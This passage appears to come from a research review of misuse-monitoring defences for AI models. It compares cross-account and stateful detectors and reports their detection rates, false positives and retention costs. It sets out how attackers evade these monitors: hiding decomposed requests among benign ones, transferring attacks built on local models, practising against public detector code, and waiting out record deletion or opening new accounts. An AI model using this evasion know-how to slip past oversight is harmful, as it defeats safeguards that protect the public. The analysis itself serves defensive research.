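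The policies included adapted versions of *TwinGate* and the monitor that groups conversations across accounts. Within the limits, both blocked almost nothing. Most of the scoring methods could tell requests for these pieces from unrelated traffic, with AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they couldn't tell the attacker from other people who wanted the same piece.

This looks much worse than Brown and colleagues' result for monitoring across accounts, but the tests differed in important ways. Brown and colleagues accepted more false positives and hid the attacks among harmless conversations that hadn't been chosen to resemble them. Sun and colleagues' main tests included many harmless requests for exactly the same pieces. When they included only one harmless request per attack request, one policy within the limits held attack success on unseen tasks to 40% on the first attempt, but it rose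 to 84% by the fifth.

How well monitoring works therefore depends on how often ordinary people ask for the same pieces, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data don't show how often they do. A monitor is more likely to catch a task that needs an unusual piece than one made entirely of common programming jobs.

### Local copies, delay and privacy

A company can monitor only the requests it receives. Chen and colleagues point out that their detector can't catch an attack developed on a local copy or a similar model, because the attacker sends only the finished image. They suggest also training the classifier on adversarial images made with other models. In one test, this cut the error rate on transferred images from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised it on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker could also practise against CIDER in private, because its code is public, and someone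 who obtains a finished jailbreak can use it without making any failed attempts first.

A monitor also needs time to gather evidence, and the attacker may get useful answers in the meantime. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, Brown and colleagues' monitor needed up to about 25 harmful steps to catch nearly all the attacks it could catch, compared with 37 for the monitor without memory. It refused 4.3% of harmless conversations at that setting.

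Keeping records for longer helps against patient attackers but exposes more of what customers write. Chen and colleagues store 256 numbers per image instead of the image, partly for privacy. The monitor that works across accounts needs more than that, because a language model has to read suspicious conversations from several customers side by side. Sun and colleagues suggest making it harder to hide behind new accounts, for example through payment, reputation or more reliable identity checks. They acknowledge that these measures reduce access and privacy. Privacy-preserving credentials, which they also mention, might lessen these problems.

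Chen and colleagues estimated that storing 100 hours of query history would cost at most $0.14 per user per month at 2019 prices. An attacker using a single account could then avoid detection only by waiting for old queries to expire, and the most effective attack would take more than a year. If the company deleted its records after one hour, the same attack would take about four days.
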